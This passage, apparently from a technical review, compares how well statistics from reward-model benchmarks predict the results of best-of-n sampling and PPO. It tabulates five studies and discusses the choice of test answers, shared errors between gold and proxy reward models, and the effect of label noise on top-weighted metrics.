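| Three right, three wrong | 0.892 | 0.943 |

The all-correct score was also the best predictor for a second language model and when a reward model was the trusted standard. To pass on a prompt with one right answer and nine wrong ones, a reward model must rank the right answer first, so the score is very close to best-of-10. Fourteen reward models are a small sample for separating values this high, but the direction of the difference fits the theory, since one wrong answer with a very high score is enough to make the selected answer wrong.

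The order reversed for PPO, where the pairwise score tended to predict better. One design explained nearly 90% of the variance in γ but 74% of that in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variance in PPO results. Kim and colleagues think a stable signal over many outputs matters more for PPO than a perfect ranking.

The choice of answers again mattered more than the choice of statistic. With one human-written right answer and one wrong answer from an early version of GPT-4, the test explained 3% of the variance in γ. When GPT-4o rewrote the right answers step by step and the wrong answers came from various models, the test explained 82%. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could often tell right from wrong by length or style in the first design.

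### Small test sets, gold models and noise

The studies differ in how closely their tests approach actual optimisation:

| Study | Reward models compared | Responses per prompt in the test | Optimisation | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 2 or 5 | Best-of-1,280, PPO | Another reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 2 or 32 | DPO | Human votes |
| Zhou and colleagues | About 8 | 2, or 3 and more | Best-of-5 | Other benchmarks |
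| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Mostly 4 | Best-of-16, PPO | Mostly checkable answers |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | 2 to 10 | Best-of-n up to 1,024, PPO | Checkable answers |

Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the final result. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward and the proxies shared a base model and most of their training labels. They probably also shared errors, which the gold reward would not have registered as a loss of quality. *PRMB* judged best-of-n picks by BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference text, which its developers acknowledge is superficial.

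Top-weighted statistics also depend heavily on a few labels. Suppose the best two of ten outputs are almost equally good, and a rater ranks them in the opposite order to the proxy. Rho falls from 1 to 0.99, but top-down correlation falls to 0.86, NDCG to 0.88 and the reciprocal rank to 0.5, even though the loss to the user is negligible. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but if near-ties are common at the top, these swaps still lower the average while barely affecting the quality of the picks. Recovery avoids this problem because it uses the quality of the selected output instead of its rank.

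Gui and colleagues' comparison of tail excess with rank accuracy was also inconclusive, and the reward models that failed there also ranked outputs badly overall. Testing whether top-weighted statistics predict the result of optimisation better than rho would require reward models with the same within-prompt rho but different errors among their top-scored outputs, and enough labels on those outputs to measure the difference. None of the five studies in the table used this design.
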